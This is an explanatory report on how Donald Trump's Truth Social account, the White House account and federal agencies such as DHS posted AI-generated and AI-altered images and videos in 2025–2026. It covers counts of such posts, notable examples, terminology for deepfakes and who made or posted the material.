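# The Trump administration's use of AI-generated imagery in its first year, 2025–2026

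## The accounts, the tools and the terms

During the first year of his second term, from 20 January 2025 to 20 January 2026, President Donald Trump, the White House and several federal agencies regularly published AI-generated pictures and videos. These showed Trump as a pope, a king, a Jedi and a fighter pilot, and his opponents handcuffed, crying or wearing a sombrero. In *Trump embraces AI deepfakes in political messaging*, an article for the news agency AFP, Chopra called Trump the first US president to use such imagery as a key tool of political communication. Some opponents have copied him. In December 2025 California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, posted an AI video of Trump and two senior officials in handcuffs.

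The administration and its allies describe its AI-generated images as jokes and satire. Critics regard them as falsehoods that carry the government's authority. Others see them mainly as a campaign technique for holding attention for a president who never stopped campaigning. Part of the disagreement is factual, such as whether viewers mistake the images for real ones, and the answer can vary with the account, the software and the kind of image.

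### The accounts

Trump's own account is @realDonaldTrump on Truth Social, a social network that opened in February 2022. Trump is the largest shareholder in its parent company, Trump Media & Technology Group, through a trust that his eldest son controls. The network is small. *Going Nuclear* (2026), in the Columbia Journalism Review, cited an estimate of 22.5 million visits in March 2026, compared with 4.4 billion for X, formerly Twitter. Trump had 12.6 million followers on Truth Social in May 2026, according to The Irish Times (2026), but his posts reach a much wider audience because news organisations report them and supporters copy them to larger platforms.

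Trump uses his personal account for government business. The watchdog group CREW gave examples in its *Request for Preservation* letter (2026), including a post directing the attorney general to prosecute three people whom Trump regarded as enemies. The letter concerned the Presidential Records Act, a 1978 law that gives the government ownership of whatever the president or his immediate staff create in the course of his official duties, but not of purely private material. CREW argued that the law covers posts about government business, even after Trump deletes them. There is a precedent in Trump's first-term account of the same name, whose deleted posts the National Archives lists among the records it is preserving in *Records Released In Response to Presidential Records Act (PRA) questions*.

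Karoline Leavitt, Trump's press secretary during the first year, has said that his posts represent official US policy, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *What 3,725 (and counting) of Trump's anti-press posts look like* (2026). In August 2026, two press organisations went to court over a paid service that offers customers early access to those posts (Fortune, 2026). Their *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) gives the price as $100,000 a month, and their case depends on the premise that the posts are government announcements.

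It is often hard to tell who made or posted an image. Leavitt has said that Trump frequently posts directly. His assistant Natalie Harp also brings him printed drafts, some taken from other people's accounts. In most cases, the New York Times could not establish whether Trump or an aide had posted an image, and in many it could not tell whether anyone in the White House had made it (*How Trump Is Using Fake Imagery to Attack Enemies and Rouse Supporters*, 2025). It is therefore usually safer to say that Trump's account posted an image than that Trump made it.

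The White House account, @WhiteHouse on X, is clearly official. Tuquero (2025), a reporter for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, noted that it had 2.9 million followers in October 2025 and carries the grey check mark that X reserves for governments. It often posts in step with Trump's account. When Trump likened himself to a king on Truth Social in February 2025, the White House account posted an AI-generated picture of him as a king within the hour, according to Rodriguez-Feo Vileira (2025) in *Trump's team keeps posting AI portraits of him — and we keep clicking*.

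Federal agencies run their own accounts. The most relevant belongs to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees immigration enforcement and includes Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). These agencies have staff, budgets and software licences, and there is documentary evidence of which software DHS holds.

### How the tools work

To make a picture, a person types a description, called a prompt, into a program such as Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, or ChatGPT, from OpenAI. The program uses a model that its developers have trained on a vast number of captioned pictures. In the most common design, a diffusion model, the developers add random specks, called noise, to each training picture, and the model learns to predict which noise to remove. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and removes it in many small steps, using the prompt to guide each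 step. Some newer systems, including the generator that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in 2025, instead build the picture piece by piece, predicting each piece from the prompt and the pieces already made. Both methods produce a new image rather than a collage of old ones. Famous people appear in so many captioned photographs that a name in the prompt may be enough to produce a likeness.

The same tools can edit a real photograph. The user uploads it and describes the change, and the model adds content that matches the surrounding light and texture. Some edits are playful, as when people turn their selfies into Renaissance-style paintings. A small, realistic edit can be harder to notice than an invented scene because most of the picture is still genuine. AI can alter sound and movement in similar ways. In 2024 Trump's account shared a video of the actor Robert De Niro in which someone had used AI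 to imitate his voice and match his lips to the new words.

AI image tools improved quickly. In 2022 they produced plainly fake images, according to the New York Times, and by 2025 they could produce lifelike video with sound. Pictures from the years between had telltale faults. In images that Trump shared in August 2024, CBS News found distorted teeth, a belt without a buckle and lettering that did not follow the folds of a T-shirt (*Trump shares fake "Swifties for Trump" images*). A month later, a PolitiFact reporter asked Meta's image generator for cats holding signs, and many of the signs had misspelled words.

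By the end of the first year, DHS had professional versions of these tools. It released an inventory of its AI software on 28 January 2026, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). The inventory lists Google's video generator Veo 3 and Adobe's Firefly, with an estimated 100 to 1,000 licences, for editing public affairs material. Government Technology reported in *DHS Using Google and Adobe AI to Make Videos* that the department uses Veo through Flow, a Google program for assembling whole films from generated clips with dialogue and background noise. The inventory does not connect any tool with a particular post, so it does not show which videos DHS made with them.

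Experts differ on how much of this is new, since political artists have always drawn their enemies and Photoshop has existed for decades. Tuquero (2024) asked two of them in *Not-so-innocent 'cat memes'*. Darren Linvill of Clemson University thought the only real difference was scale, because a pen-and-ink drawing might stir the same feelings, but anyone with an internet connection can now make and spread such an image. Jevin West of the University of Washington thought the new images were more convincing, and possibly more dangerous, because they were closer to reality. Both were discussing fairly cartoonish pictures of cats, and West's point applies more strongly to the video of 2025.

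### What to call the images

An *AI-generated image* is a picture or video made wholly or mainly by a generative AI model, usually from a typed description. One example is the picture of Trump in papal robes that both his account and the White House account posted in May 2025, less than two weeks after Pope Francis died.

An *altered photograph* is a real photograph in which someone has changed an element, such as a face, with AI or other software. In January 2026 the White House account posted one of the arrest of the civil rights lawyer Nekima Levy Armstrong, with her face changed so that she seemed to be weeping. Recordings can be altered in the same way. In autumn 2025 Trump's account posted a real television interview with Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives, to which someone had added four AI-generated Trumps playing in a mariachi band.

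A *deepfake* is realistic AI-made video, image or audio that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. The soundtrack of a September 2025 clip contains one, an imitation of Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer's voice disparaging his own party. Jeffries stands beside him in a pasted-on sombrero and moustache that few people could take for real, so one video can be lifelike in one part and cartoonish in another. Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) note in *Generative Propaganda* that some writers use "deepfake" only for images made without the subject's consent, while others apply it to everything generative AI produces.

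A *meme* is a picture, clip or phrase that people copy, adapt and pass on, generally as a joke. The word describes how something circulates, and many memes involve no AI. An AI-generated image of kittens holding a sign asking people to vote for Trump was also a meme, because supporters shared it and made variants.

Other terms describe purpose or effect. *Slopaganda* (Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard, 2025) adopts definitions for three of them. Misinformation is misleading whether or not anyone meant it to be, disinformation is designed to deceive, and propaganda is the intentional manipulation of beliefs for political ends, even if it consists entirely of true statements. The paper then adds a term of its own. "Slop" is a recent word for unwanted AI-generated content, and "slopaganda" is slop that someone spreads to manipulate beliefs for political ends. People have since applied the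 word to Trump's posts, but it fits them unevenly, because many of his followers plainly want the images and it is disputed whether the images manipulate anyone's beliefs.

The *liar's dividend* is the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake once fakes are common. In August 2024, for example, Trump falsely claimed that AI had created a photograph of the crowd at a rally for Kamala Harris, his Democratic opponent. A *watermark* here is a hidden signal that an AI tool puts into its output so that software can recognise it later.

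### Obvious or hidden, promotional or derogatory

Because "deepfake" is such a broad term, Daepp and colleagues classify AI depictions of politicians in two ways. First, the use of AI is either obvious or hidden, depending on whether viewers are meant to see that the image is made up. A label can make it obvious, but a cartoonish or exaggerated style more often does. Second, the image is either promotional or derogatory, depending on whether it flatters or demeans its subject. They developed the scheme from interviews in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections, and it applies fairly well to American material.

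| | Obvious | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Promotional | "Soft fake": Trump as pope, May 2025 | "Auth fake": news clip of Trump promoting "medbeds", September 2025 (doubtful) |
| Derogatory | "Deep roast": Senator Elizabeth Warren in tears, dressed as Madonna in *Evita*, 2025 | "Deep fake": no clear case in the first year; the nearest is the arrest of Barack Obama, July 2025 |

Examples are easy to find for the left-hand column but not for the right-hand one. An "auth fake" is a serious depiction that its subject has authorised, such as a speech dubbed into another language. The medbed clip imitated a Fox News report and showed Trump promoting a fictional bed that cures diseases. His account posted it and soon deleted it. Nobody has established whether he knew that the clip was AI-made. If he did not, whoever produced it was responsible for the concealment, and Trump was among the people deceived.

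The Obama video shows officers dragging the former president away in handcuffs while Trump looks on, smiling. The New York Times found a few Truth Social users asking whether it had really happened. But a former president's arrest would have led news bulletins worldwide, so the maker could expect viewers to recognize the video as fake. The altered photograph of Levy Armstrong, which appeared days after the first year ended, fits the "deep fake" cell much better because it was realistic and unflattering and showed an event that had taken place.

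Some posts do not fit the scheme. In October 2025, after nationwide "No Kings" protests, Trump's account posted a video of him as a fighter pilot dropping excrement on the protesters, which both glorifies him and degrades them. Other posts are about policy and show no politician to flatter or mock. Daepp and colleagues also use "deep fake" only for images that are both derogatory and hidden. This is narrower than the ordinary definition given above, under which the medbed clip is also a deepfake.

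### Before January 2025

Trump was a subject of AI images before he became known for sharing them. In 2023, during his court appearances in Manhattan, Democrats passed around AI pictures of him in handcuffs and running from the police. His account had begun posting AI imagery in late 2022, and the New York Times counted at least 19 images or videos supporting his campaign in the run-up to the 2024 election. One pair of pictures contrasted an idyllic scene with an overcrowded one full of rubbish to illustrate the supposed effects of "open borders".

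The posts drew wide notice in August 2024, around the Democratic convention in Chicago. Trump's account shared a fake image of a woman resembling Harris in front of a communist rally and a fake video of Trump dancing with Elon Musk. It also shared several pictures about the singer Taylor Swift, with the caption "I accept!" One showed Swift dressed as Uncle Sam and urging people to vote for Trump. The Associated Press reported in *Trump's post of fake Taylor Swift endorsement is his latest embrace* that Swift had not endorsed anyone. She endorsed Harris the next month. The post also included AI images of young women in "Swifties for Trump" shirts, one of them labelled as satire, and two genuine photographs of a supporter wearing such a shirt at a rally in Wisconsin. Trump did not distinguish the satire, the false endorsement and the real photographs from one another.

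In September 2024, Trump and his running mate, JD Vance, were claiming, without credible evidence, that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were stealing and eating pets. On 9 September, Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee posted a picture of Trump cradling a duck and a cat. Trump's account then posted a picture of a cat carrying a rifle and another of Trump on a private plane among cats and ducks. FOX 35 Orlando's *AI memes of cats, Trump and Harris flood social media during debate* (2024) places those two posts just before the televised debate of 10 September, at which Trump repeated the claim to 67 million viewers. His account posted more pictures two days later.

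The pictures could spread the story even if nobody thought they were real. On Facebook, PolitiFact found people who did not care that a video of armed cats was AI-made, and others who wrote as if the thefts had happened. Ohio's governor said on 16 September that the authorities had received at least 33 bomb threats, all false alarms. The researchers PolitiFact interviewed would not attribute the threats specifically to the images, because the claim was also circulating in speeches and ordinary posts.

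Trump's campaign said in 2024 that it did not use tools from any AI company, and supporters made at least some of the images for it. Paul Ingrassia, a lawyer and commentator, told the Associated Press that he had used Grok to make a picture of Trump emerging from a lion's den, and that it took seconds (ABC News ran the story as *AI is helping shape the 2024 presidential race*). He sent campaign staff his newsletter with the picture in it, and Trump's account posted the newsletter the same day. Ingrassia's contact on the campaign replied that Trump loved the image, and asked how he had made it.

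## What Trump's own account posted

Chopra called Trump the first US president to use AI-generated imagery as a key tool of political communication. Joe Biden is the only other president to have held office since capable image generators appeared in about 2022, so other current politicians, who have the same software, make a better comparison. NBC News' *On Truth Social, Trump has embraced AI media to attack foes*, a review from October 2025, found few if any politicians who posted AI videos more often than Trump.

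Whether the images were a "key" tool depends partly on what share of the account's posts included them. Several newsrooms have counted these posts, but they covered different periods and used different counting rules.

### The counts

The New York Times found at least 62 posts with AI-generated images on Trump's account from late 2022 to October 2025. At least 19 were from his 2024 campaign, so at most 43 of the 62 can date from his second term. This is reasonably consistent with Tuquero's count for PolitiFact, which found 36 posts between the inauguration and 23 October 2025. Of these, 21 promoted or sensationalised Trump or his administration, 12 degraded his opponents and three pressed his message on an issue. One of the three, a response to criticism of his decision to accept a luxury jet from Qatar, showed the Statue of Liberty with a sign around its neck reading "gift from a foreign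 nation".

The Financial Times, in a later count republished by The Irish Times, found at least 75 AI posts between the start of 2026 and late May. Eight came in April and 57 in the first three weeks of May.

| Count | Period | Posts with AI-generated images | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | Late 2022 to October 2025 | At least 62 | Doubtful cases; real videos edited with AI filters |
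| NBC News | January to early October 2025 | "Dozens", about half of them in August and September | About a dozen posts with cruder digital edits |
| Tuquero, for PolitiFact | 20 January to 23 October 2025 | 36 | No rule given |
| Financial Times, in The Irish Times | January to late May 2026 | At least 75 | No list given, but a "conservative methodology" |

The 75 posts with AI-generated images that the Financial Times found made up just under 3% of the more than 2,700 posts it counted. Almost half of the 2,700 included a picture or video, and about one in 18 of those contained AI-generated images. The share rose sharply in May. NPR's *Trump's Truth Social lays bare narrow obsessions of an extremely online president* counted 2,249 posts from January to April 2026, and the 18 AI posts that the Financial Times found in those months are 0.8% of that total. That leaves roughly 450 posts for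 the first three weeks of May, of which 57, about one in eight, contained AI-generated images. The shares for these two periods are estimates, since the two newsrooms may have counted posts differently.

The share was also tiny during the first year. *The Late-Night Truth Social Storms* (DeBarros and Linskey, 2026), a Wall Street Journal analysis, found at least 8,800 posts between the inauguration and mid-May 2026, or about 18 a day. At that pace, the account would have published about 5,000 posts by the time PolitiFact stopped counting, and the 36 that PolitiFact counted would be about 0.7% of them.

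All these figures are probably too low. The New York Times used detection software, checked the results by eye and dropped anything its reporters could not clearly identify as AI-made. NBC News excluded posts with older kinds of manipulation, such as a photograph of the comedian Rosie O'Donnell warped to make her look heavier. As image generators improve, more of their images will pass for photographs and escape this kind of search. There is also no complete figure for the first year, because none of the counts covers the last ten weeks of 2025. Those weeks include the busiest day of the term, 1 December, when DeBarros and Linskey found nearly 160 posts.

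Even if the Financial Times missed as many AI posts as it found, the share would remain below 6%, so the images were a regular but small part of Trump's feed in the first year. Calling them "key" is fair only if the word refers to the attention that particular posts attracted. Some had tens of millions of views on X. In an interview with Chopra, Joshua Tucker of New York University described AI-generated images as one tool among many, along with Trump's written posts.

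AI posts on Trump's account became more frequent as 2025 went on. Tuquero counted 15 after 2 September, about two a week. Before that, the account had averaged fewer than one a week.

### The main posts

The account's AI images usually showed Trump himself. NBC News found images of him as a pole vaulter, a train conductor, a SWAT officer and a member of the rock band Journey. Six days after the inauguration, the account posted an image of him in a pinstripe suit and fedora beside a sign reading "FAFO", short for a crude warning that troublemakers will suffer for it. An image from 29 January carried the words "Watch the Water", a phrase popular with followers of QAnon, a conspiracy theory in which Trump is secretly fighting a ring of powerful child abusers. At least four of the AI posts NBC News examined referred to QAnon. The account rarely labelled its AI images as such.

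The first of these posts to cause an international row was "Trump Gaza", an AI-generated video. Tuquero dates the post to 25 February 2025, and Reuters' *'Ban AI for political use,' says co-creator of Trump Gaza AI video* dates it to the 26th. Trump had recently proposed that the United States take over the Gaza Strip, resettle its Palestinian residents and turn it into the "Riviera of the Middle East". The video shows a beachfront of high-rise resorts with Trump's name on them in gold, and a giant golden statue of him. Money falls from the sky, bearded men dance in bikinis, and Trump and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, sunbathe near a sign reading "Trump Gaza".

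Solo Avital and Ariel Vromen, two film-makers in Los Angeles, made the video as satire while trying out a new program called Arcana. They run EyeMix Visuals, a company that uses AI in making commercials. The work took eight hours, according to Fortune (2025). Avital said they first showed it to close friends, who all understood the joke, and Vromen put it online in early February but deleted it a few hours later. Neither knows how Trump got it. In an NBC News interview carried by NBC10 Boston, Vromen recalled sharing an early version with the actor Mel Gibson, whom Trump had named a special ambassador to Hollywood. The pair said they had never meant to become a "propaganda machine".

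Trump's account added nothing to suggest that the video was a parody. Schneid and Chow (2025), in *How Trump’s Use of AI Videos Is Changing His Political Playbook*, reported that many people took the post as an endorsement of his plan, and that Western and Arab leaders condemned it. Democratic lawmakers and advocates for Palestinian rights called it insulting. The White House replied that Trump was "a visionary"; it did not say the video was a joke. Avital told the Guardian, as The Independent reported, that satire depends on the context in which people see it, and that here there had been none. By March he wanted a ban on the political use of AI. His case is a warning against judging these images by what their makers intended, because a president can use an unaltered parody of his policy to promote it.

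The picture of Trump in papal robes followed on 2 May, soon after he had joked to reporters that he would like to be pope. Some Catholics objected. Trump answered that "the Catholics loved it" and that only the "fake news media" had failed to see the joke. He also said he had nothing to do with the image and somebody else had made it. When a reporter pointed out that the official White House account had also posted it, he shrugged. 404 Media's *The AI Slop Presidency* counted at least seven pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered media from the administration that weekend.

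The posts about opponents became harsher in the summer. The video of Barack Obama being arrested in the Oval Office appeared on 20 July. A later scene shows him behind bars in an orange jumpsuit. About an hour afterwards the account posted a video of men in suits standing handcuffed in front of the Capitol with their backs to the camera. At the time, many of Trump's own supporters were angry about his administration's handling of its files on Jeffrey Epstein, the dead financier and sex offender. Trump was also accusing Obama of rigging the 2016 and 2020 elections, an accusation that Obama's spokesperson called "bizarre" and "ridiculous". None of the newsrooms that reviewed the account named the maker of the arrest video. Before the end of the month the account had also shown Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, in handcuffs.

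Some images concerned things the government might actually do. In August the account showed Trump at the bell of the New York Stock Exchange beside a sign for the "Great American Mortgage Corporation". No such company seems to exist, but officials were discussing a sale of the government's stakes in two mortgage giants, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. On 6 September, while Trump was considering sending the National Guard to Chicago, the account posted "Chipocalypse Now", which put him into *Apocalypse Now*, the 1979 Vietnam War film in which an officer says he loves the smell of napalm in the morning. The caption replaced napalm with deportations, and the account added that Chicago was about to find out "why it's called the Department of WAR", Trump's new name for the Defense Department. Daniel Schiff, who researches political deepfakes at Purdue University, told NBC News that it can be hard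 to tell whether such posts announce a plan or only express a wish. The Chicago post was an obvious parody, but people in the city couldn't tell from it how likely a deployment was.

Trump's account posted a fake Fox News report about "medbeds" on the last weekend of September. The video included an AI-generated version of his daughter-in-law, Lara. Leavitt told reporters that Trump "saw the video and posted it and then took it down", and that he had every right to because it was his account. She did not say why he had posted it. If he watched it properly, he was better placed than most viewers to recognize it as fake, because he would have known that he had not made the announcement it reported.

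The video of Hakeem Jeffries in a sombrero appeared on 29 September, shortly after he and Chuck Schumer met Trump at the White House to discuss government funding. The two sides did not agree, and much of the government shut down on 1 October. Over mariachi music, the imitation of Schumer's voice says that "nobody likes Democrats" and repeats a false Republican claim that the party had forced the shutdown to give free health care to immigrants in the country illegally. The video was the account's most reshared AI post of the year up to late October. Jeffries called it racist in a television interview, and the account used that interview in its next post, the one with the four mariachi Trumps. A third video, posted late on 2 October, shows Trump tossing a red cap onto someone's head in the Oval Office and laughing. NBC News thought this video more likely to mislead people than, for example,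 a picture of Trump beside a roaring lion.

Trump's account posted the fighter-jet video on 18 October, the day millions of people attended the "No Kings" protests. Trump wears a crown, and the plane has "King Trump" written on it. The next day he told reporters that he was not a king and worked hard for the country. The Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, defended the video as satire. In another clip from the account, Democratic leaders kneel while Trump waves a sword during what looks like a coronation.

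The account also posted lighter material, such as a November 2025 video of Trump and the Portuguese footballer Cristiano Ronaldo kicking a ball around in the Oval Office. Trump called Ronaldo a "GREAT GUY" who was "really smart and cool". Daniel Schiff found it notable that so much of the account's AI material was positive, after researchers and journalists had spent years focusing on scams and attacks.

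### How a post reaches the account

Trump has consistently said that other people make the images. In August 2024, when Fox Business asked whether he feared a lawsuit over the false Taylor Swift endorsement, he said the pictures "were all made up by other people", according to Michigan Public (2024). He gave the same answer about the pope image. In September 2025 he told reporters about a video that showed him growing from a baby into an adult. He found it "a little bit scary" and recalled asking who had made it. His account had posted a video like that on 4 July.

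Reporters' findings mostly agree with him. About two-thirds of the AI posts in the NBC News review were direct posts, and the rest were reposts. But a direct post isn't necessarily original. NPR reported that the account routinely takes a video from X and posts it on Truth Social without naming the source, then reposts its own post with a screenshot of the original. This may be a makeshift way to share things between the two platforms, which aren't connected. One borrowed video can therefore produce two posts, the first of which looks like the account's own work.

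The makers of some of the images and videos are known. The Dilley 3000 Meme Team, a loose group of online video-makers loyal to Trump, produced the Grim Reaper video that the account posted on 2 October 2025. It shows Russell Vought, the White House budget director, dressed as Death, and was posted while his office was planning mass dismissals. The group's leader, Brenden Dilley, is a podcaster and former congressional candidate who wrote during the 2024 campaign that truth no longer mattered and that "all you have to do is go viral". Trump had been posting the group's videos since March 2023, according to New York Times reporting cited by Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group. Trump's account also shared an AI-generated image of him wearing a Nobel Peace Prize medal, which the office of Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu had posted on 9 October 2025. The account shared it three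 days later, after the prize had gone to someone else.

After Trump, the most important person in this process inside the White House appears to be Natalie Harp, the assistant who brings him printed drafts. DeBarros and Linskey interviewed people who know how she works and reported that she or other advisers pick material they think Trump will like, and he approves some of it. She then logs on to his account, sometimes outside normal working hours, and posts the approved items in batches. She does not usually show the drafts to the chief of staff's office, the communications staff or national security officials, which frustrates some White House officials. Leavitt similarly told NPR that staff sometimes publish late at night what Trump approved the day before.

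Harp's role seems to have grown. Dan Scavino, a deputy chief of staff, had posted memes and videos for Trump for years. According to a Washington Post report summarised in Raw Story's *Insiders reveal Trump's own digital team left shocked by Truth Social rants*, Scavino still managed most of Trump's social media, but the late-night posts sometimes surprised even him, and Trump dictated posts to Harp. In August 2026 sources told Zeteo that Harp was "the new Scavino".

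According to all these reports, Trump approves whatever his account publishes. That makes him responsible for the images even when he neither made nor posted them, and it weakens the defense that somebody else did it as a joke. But he may not look closely at what he approves. A printout can show only a few stills from a video, and someone reviewing a stack of drafts may not watch each clip to the end. In February 2026, his account posted a video that ended by showing Barack and Michelle Obama as apes. Trump said he had seen only the beginning. The White House blamed a staff member for posting it "erroneously", but people familiar with the matter told DeBarros and Linskey that Harp had posted it at Trump's direction.

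Even so, it is unclear who made or posted most of the images, and whether Trump always knew that they were AI-made. The White House did not answer AFP's questions on the subject for a 2025 report, which Arab News ran as *‘AI president’*, or for another in June 2026. Steven Cheung, the White House communications director, told the Wall Street Journal that officials "don't discuss internal deliberations of how the process works". Most of the evidence for Harp's role dates from 2026, and her methods may have been different when the account posted "Trump Gaza".

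### Growth during 2026

The account posted between 18 and 20 times a day in both 2025 and 2026, but the proportion of AI-generated images changed, and from May 2026 the account often posted them in bursts. The Daily Beast's *Trump, 79, Unloads Avalanche of AI Slop in Truth Social Spiral* (2026) counted 16 posts in 90 minutes on 9 May, nine of them with AI imagery. The images included a sunken Iranian navy and a cage fight on the White House lawn. The United States had been at war with Iran since the end of February, and Trump as a victorious commander became a standard subject. An AFP report in Malay Mail (2026) described images from early June that showed him in gold armour above a fleet of warships, on horseback beside George Washington, and as a giant towering over Greenland.

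On 26 July the account posted more than 40 AI-generated pictures within several hours, according to Raw Story's *Trump's 'insane' AI image posting spree alarms onlookers* (2026). PolitiFact had found fewer AI-generated posts than that in the first nine months of the term. One count is of pictures and the other of posts, so they aren't directly comparable, but the pace in July was far faster. One of the July pictures showed Trump standing on an Iranian oil tanker and claiming it for the United States. Another showed three late-night comedians begging on a pavement.

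Trump's account posted a similar burst on 6 September, the Sunday of Labor Day weekend. The Daily Beast's *Trump, 80, Slips Into AI Fantasy in 37-Post Spree* (2026) counted 37 posts, and Gizmodo's *Trump’s Ten-Hour AI Social Media Bender Sparks Fresh Fears of Cognitive Decline* described their contents. A fighter jet attacks Kharg, the island from which Iran exports most of its oil, under the words "Bye bye, Kharg". The jet has three exhaust nozzles, while real fighter jets have one or two. Maps show New Mexico as "New America", shortly after Trump signed an order renaming Lake Ontario "Lake America". As with the Chicago image a year earlier, it was unclear whether this was a joke or advance notice.

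The bursts drew calls for Trump's removal under the 25th Amendment, which lets the vice-president and cabinet take over from a president who cannot do the job. Trump posted another set of AI-generated images after the midterm elections of 3 November, and Rosciglione (2026), in *Trump Sparks Calls for the 25th Amendment Over His AI Slop Fantasy*, reported the same calls on 16 November.

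## What the White House account and federal agencies posted

Trump's own account published most of the AI-generated images, but official accounts posted them too. Tuquero found at least 14 posts involving AI on the White House account between the inauguration and 23 October 2025, or about one every three weeks. Some of the 14 may be altered photographs rather than pictures made from scratch, since "involving AI" could cover both.

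### The White House account

The picture of Trump in a crown, posted on 19 February 2025, imitated the cover of Time magazine and had the headline "Long Live the King". The post announced that New York was "saved" after Trump moved to cancel congestion pricing, a charge on drivers entering the busiest part of Manhattan.

On 27 March the account posted a cartoon of a real woman whom ICE had arrested. Axios' *Trump turns migrants into memes to promote deportation agenda* (2025) described her as crying while a stern-looking immigration official handcuffs her. The cartoon is in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese company that made *Spirited Away*. OpenAI had released a new version of ChatGPT two days earlier, and many people online were using it to make portraits in that style.

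More is known about the origin of this cartoon than about most of the official images. According to The Daily Beast's *How These White House Aides Twist Hit Memes Into MAGA Trolls*, the cartoon's creators used ChatGPT, and a few young aides in the communications office made the account's memes. They included Billy McLaughlin, the director of digital content, and two more senior officials, Alex Pfeiffer and Kaelan Dorr. All three shared the cartoon on their own accounts. McLaughlin added the words "Fenty girl bye", apparently a pun on the opioid fentanyl. Pfeiffer wrote that the woman was a convicted fentanyl dealer and that some people were more upset about a drawing than about the poisoning of Americans. The article did not identify which aide, if any, typed the prompt.

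The account posted repeatedly about deportation. In April it shared a poster of Trump and Vance as Ghibli-style strongmen, with a quotation from an interview in which Vance discussed deportations to El Salvador. *Memes* (2025), a survey by the free-expression group Index on Censorship, noted that many of those deportations were probably unlawful because the people deported had no chance to plead their case. 404 Media reported that the administration also published posters of people it had deported, in the style of Barack Obama's "Hope" poster, over the first weekend of May.

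Other posts flattered Trump. The White House account's *Star Wars* picture, from the same weekend in May, shows him with bulging muscles. Tuquero called him a Jedi, one of the films' heroes, while 404 Media said he might be a Sith, one of the villains. Another image shows him walking through a dusty Roman-style arena. On 22 July the account posted a video of a golden White House and dismissed the "haters" who would say it was AI. People often make this joke online about plainly fake pictures, so the comment reads more like an admission than a denial.

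On 23 September, the account posted the picture of Elizabeth Warren in tears, dressed as Madonna playing Eva Perón, a former Argentine first lady. Warren had criticised Trump's financial support for Javier Milei, the president of Argentina.

In December, a short video on X, TikTok and the White House website showed Santa Claus going through a "naughty list" of reporters and news organisations that Trump had attacked. Atlanta Black Star's *Trump Signs Off on a White House Video So Extreme* (2025) described the clip as AI-generated and reported that it disappeared within hours.

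Around the new year, the White House account posted a trailer for a nonexistent animated film about Somali immigrants and daycare centres in Minnesota. An influencer's video alleging widespread fraud at the centres had just gone viral. The allegations had some basis, since state and federal prosecutors had been investigating fraud there for years and had already charged and convicted dozens of people. But the trailer denigrated Somali immigrants generally, according to The Independent's *Trump administration shares AI-generated fake trailer denigrating Somali immigrants*. Trump had also called Somali immigrants "garbage". In the same dispute, the government froze federal child care funding to all states, and the Small Business Administration suspended nearly 7,000 borrowers in Minnesota.

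The White House has also used AI for more conventional purposes, such as "Road to Liberty", a series made with the conservative media organisation PragerU in which AI-animated figures from the American Revolution address the viewer. The historian Seth Cotlar pointed out in 404 Media's *White House Partners With PragerU to Make AI-Slopified Founding Fathers* that the figures were almost all white men, and that even conservative histories used to include a few Black figures.

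### Homeland Security and other departments

DHS posted a great deal about deportation during the first year, much of it without AI. Michigan Public's *What's behind the Trump administration's immigration memes?* (2025) described ICE recruitment posters in the style of the Second World War and an 1872 painting that celebrates white settlers displacing Native Americans. In February 2025, the White House account also posted "ASMR: Illegal Alien Deportation Flight", a video named after a genre of soothing sound recordings that used real footage of officials shackling people before a flight. Posts with a harsh or mocking tone were therefore not necessarily made with AI.

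In June 2025 DHS posted an apparently AI-generated image of alligators in ICE caps outside a prison. It referred to "Alligator Alcatraz", an immigration detention centre on an abandoned airport in the Florida Everglades that human rights groups were already objecting to. In December the department posted a video of Santa Claus as an ICE agent, suiting up and handcuffing someone in the street, with a warning to avoid "ICE Air" and the naughty list. The Daily Beast's *DHS Gives Santa ICE Makeover in Deranged Christmas Video* called the video AI-generated and quoted a former DHS chief of staff from Trump's first term, who had described the department's videos as "creepy" and "wildly irresponsible".

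In August 2025 the Department of Labor posted an AI-generated recruitment image with a link to the government's apprenticeship programme. It showed a strong white man and was styled as a worn mid-twentieth-century poster. Index on Censorship compared it with Soviet and Nazi propaganda. American wartime posters used the same heroic style, so the comparison a viewer makes depends partly on which posters they have in mind.

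The evidence that AI made these images is generally weaker than it is for "Trump Gaza", whose makers described how they made it. For most of the official posts, the only evidence is a reporter's description. Tuquero, Axios and Index on Censorship did not explain how they identified AI or cite results from detection software.

| Post | Account and date | Evidence that it is AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
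| Trump in a crown | White House, 19 February 2025 | Reported by Tuquero |
| Cartoon of an arrested woman | White House, 27 March 2025 | Reported by Axios and others; The Daily Beast named ChatGPT as the tool |
| Trump as a Jedi | White House, May 2025 | Reported by Tuquero and 404 Media |
| Alligators in ICE caps | DHS, June 2025 | Reported by Index on Censorship |
| Poster of a worker | Department of Labor, August 2025 | Reported by Index on Censorship |
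| Warren as Madonna | White House, 23 September 2025 | Reported by Tuquero |
| Santa's list of journalists | White House, December 2025 | Reported by Atlanta Black Star |
| Santa as an ICE agent | DHS, December 2025 | Reported by The Daily Beast |
| Trailer about Somali immigrants | White House, around the new year | Reported by The Independent |

Reporters could be wrong that some of these images are AI-generated. An illustrator could have drawn the alligators or the worker by hand, and these pictures can't be checked against a real event, as a fake news report can. The method may not matter much to someone who objects to how the pictures portray immigrants, but it does matter for counting AI posts and for judging how much the new software has changed official communication.

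### What the DHS inventory disclosed

Reporters have better evidence about the software DHS has than about any single DHS post. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies, told them to publish lists of how they use AI, starting on 28 January 2026. DHS was among the first to publish a substantial list. Most of it covers work other than posts, and law enforcement is the most common use, Nextgov reported. One entry is a tool from the data company Palantir that helps deportation officers extract information from records such as warrants, according to FedScoop.

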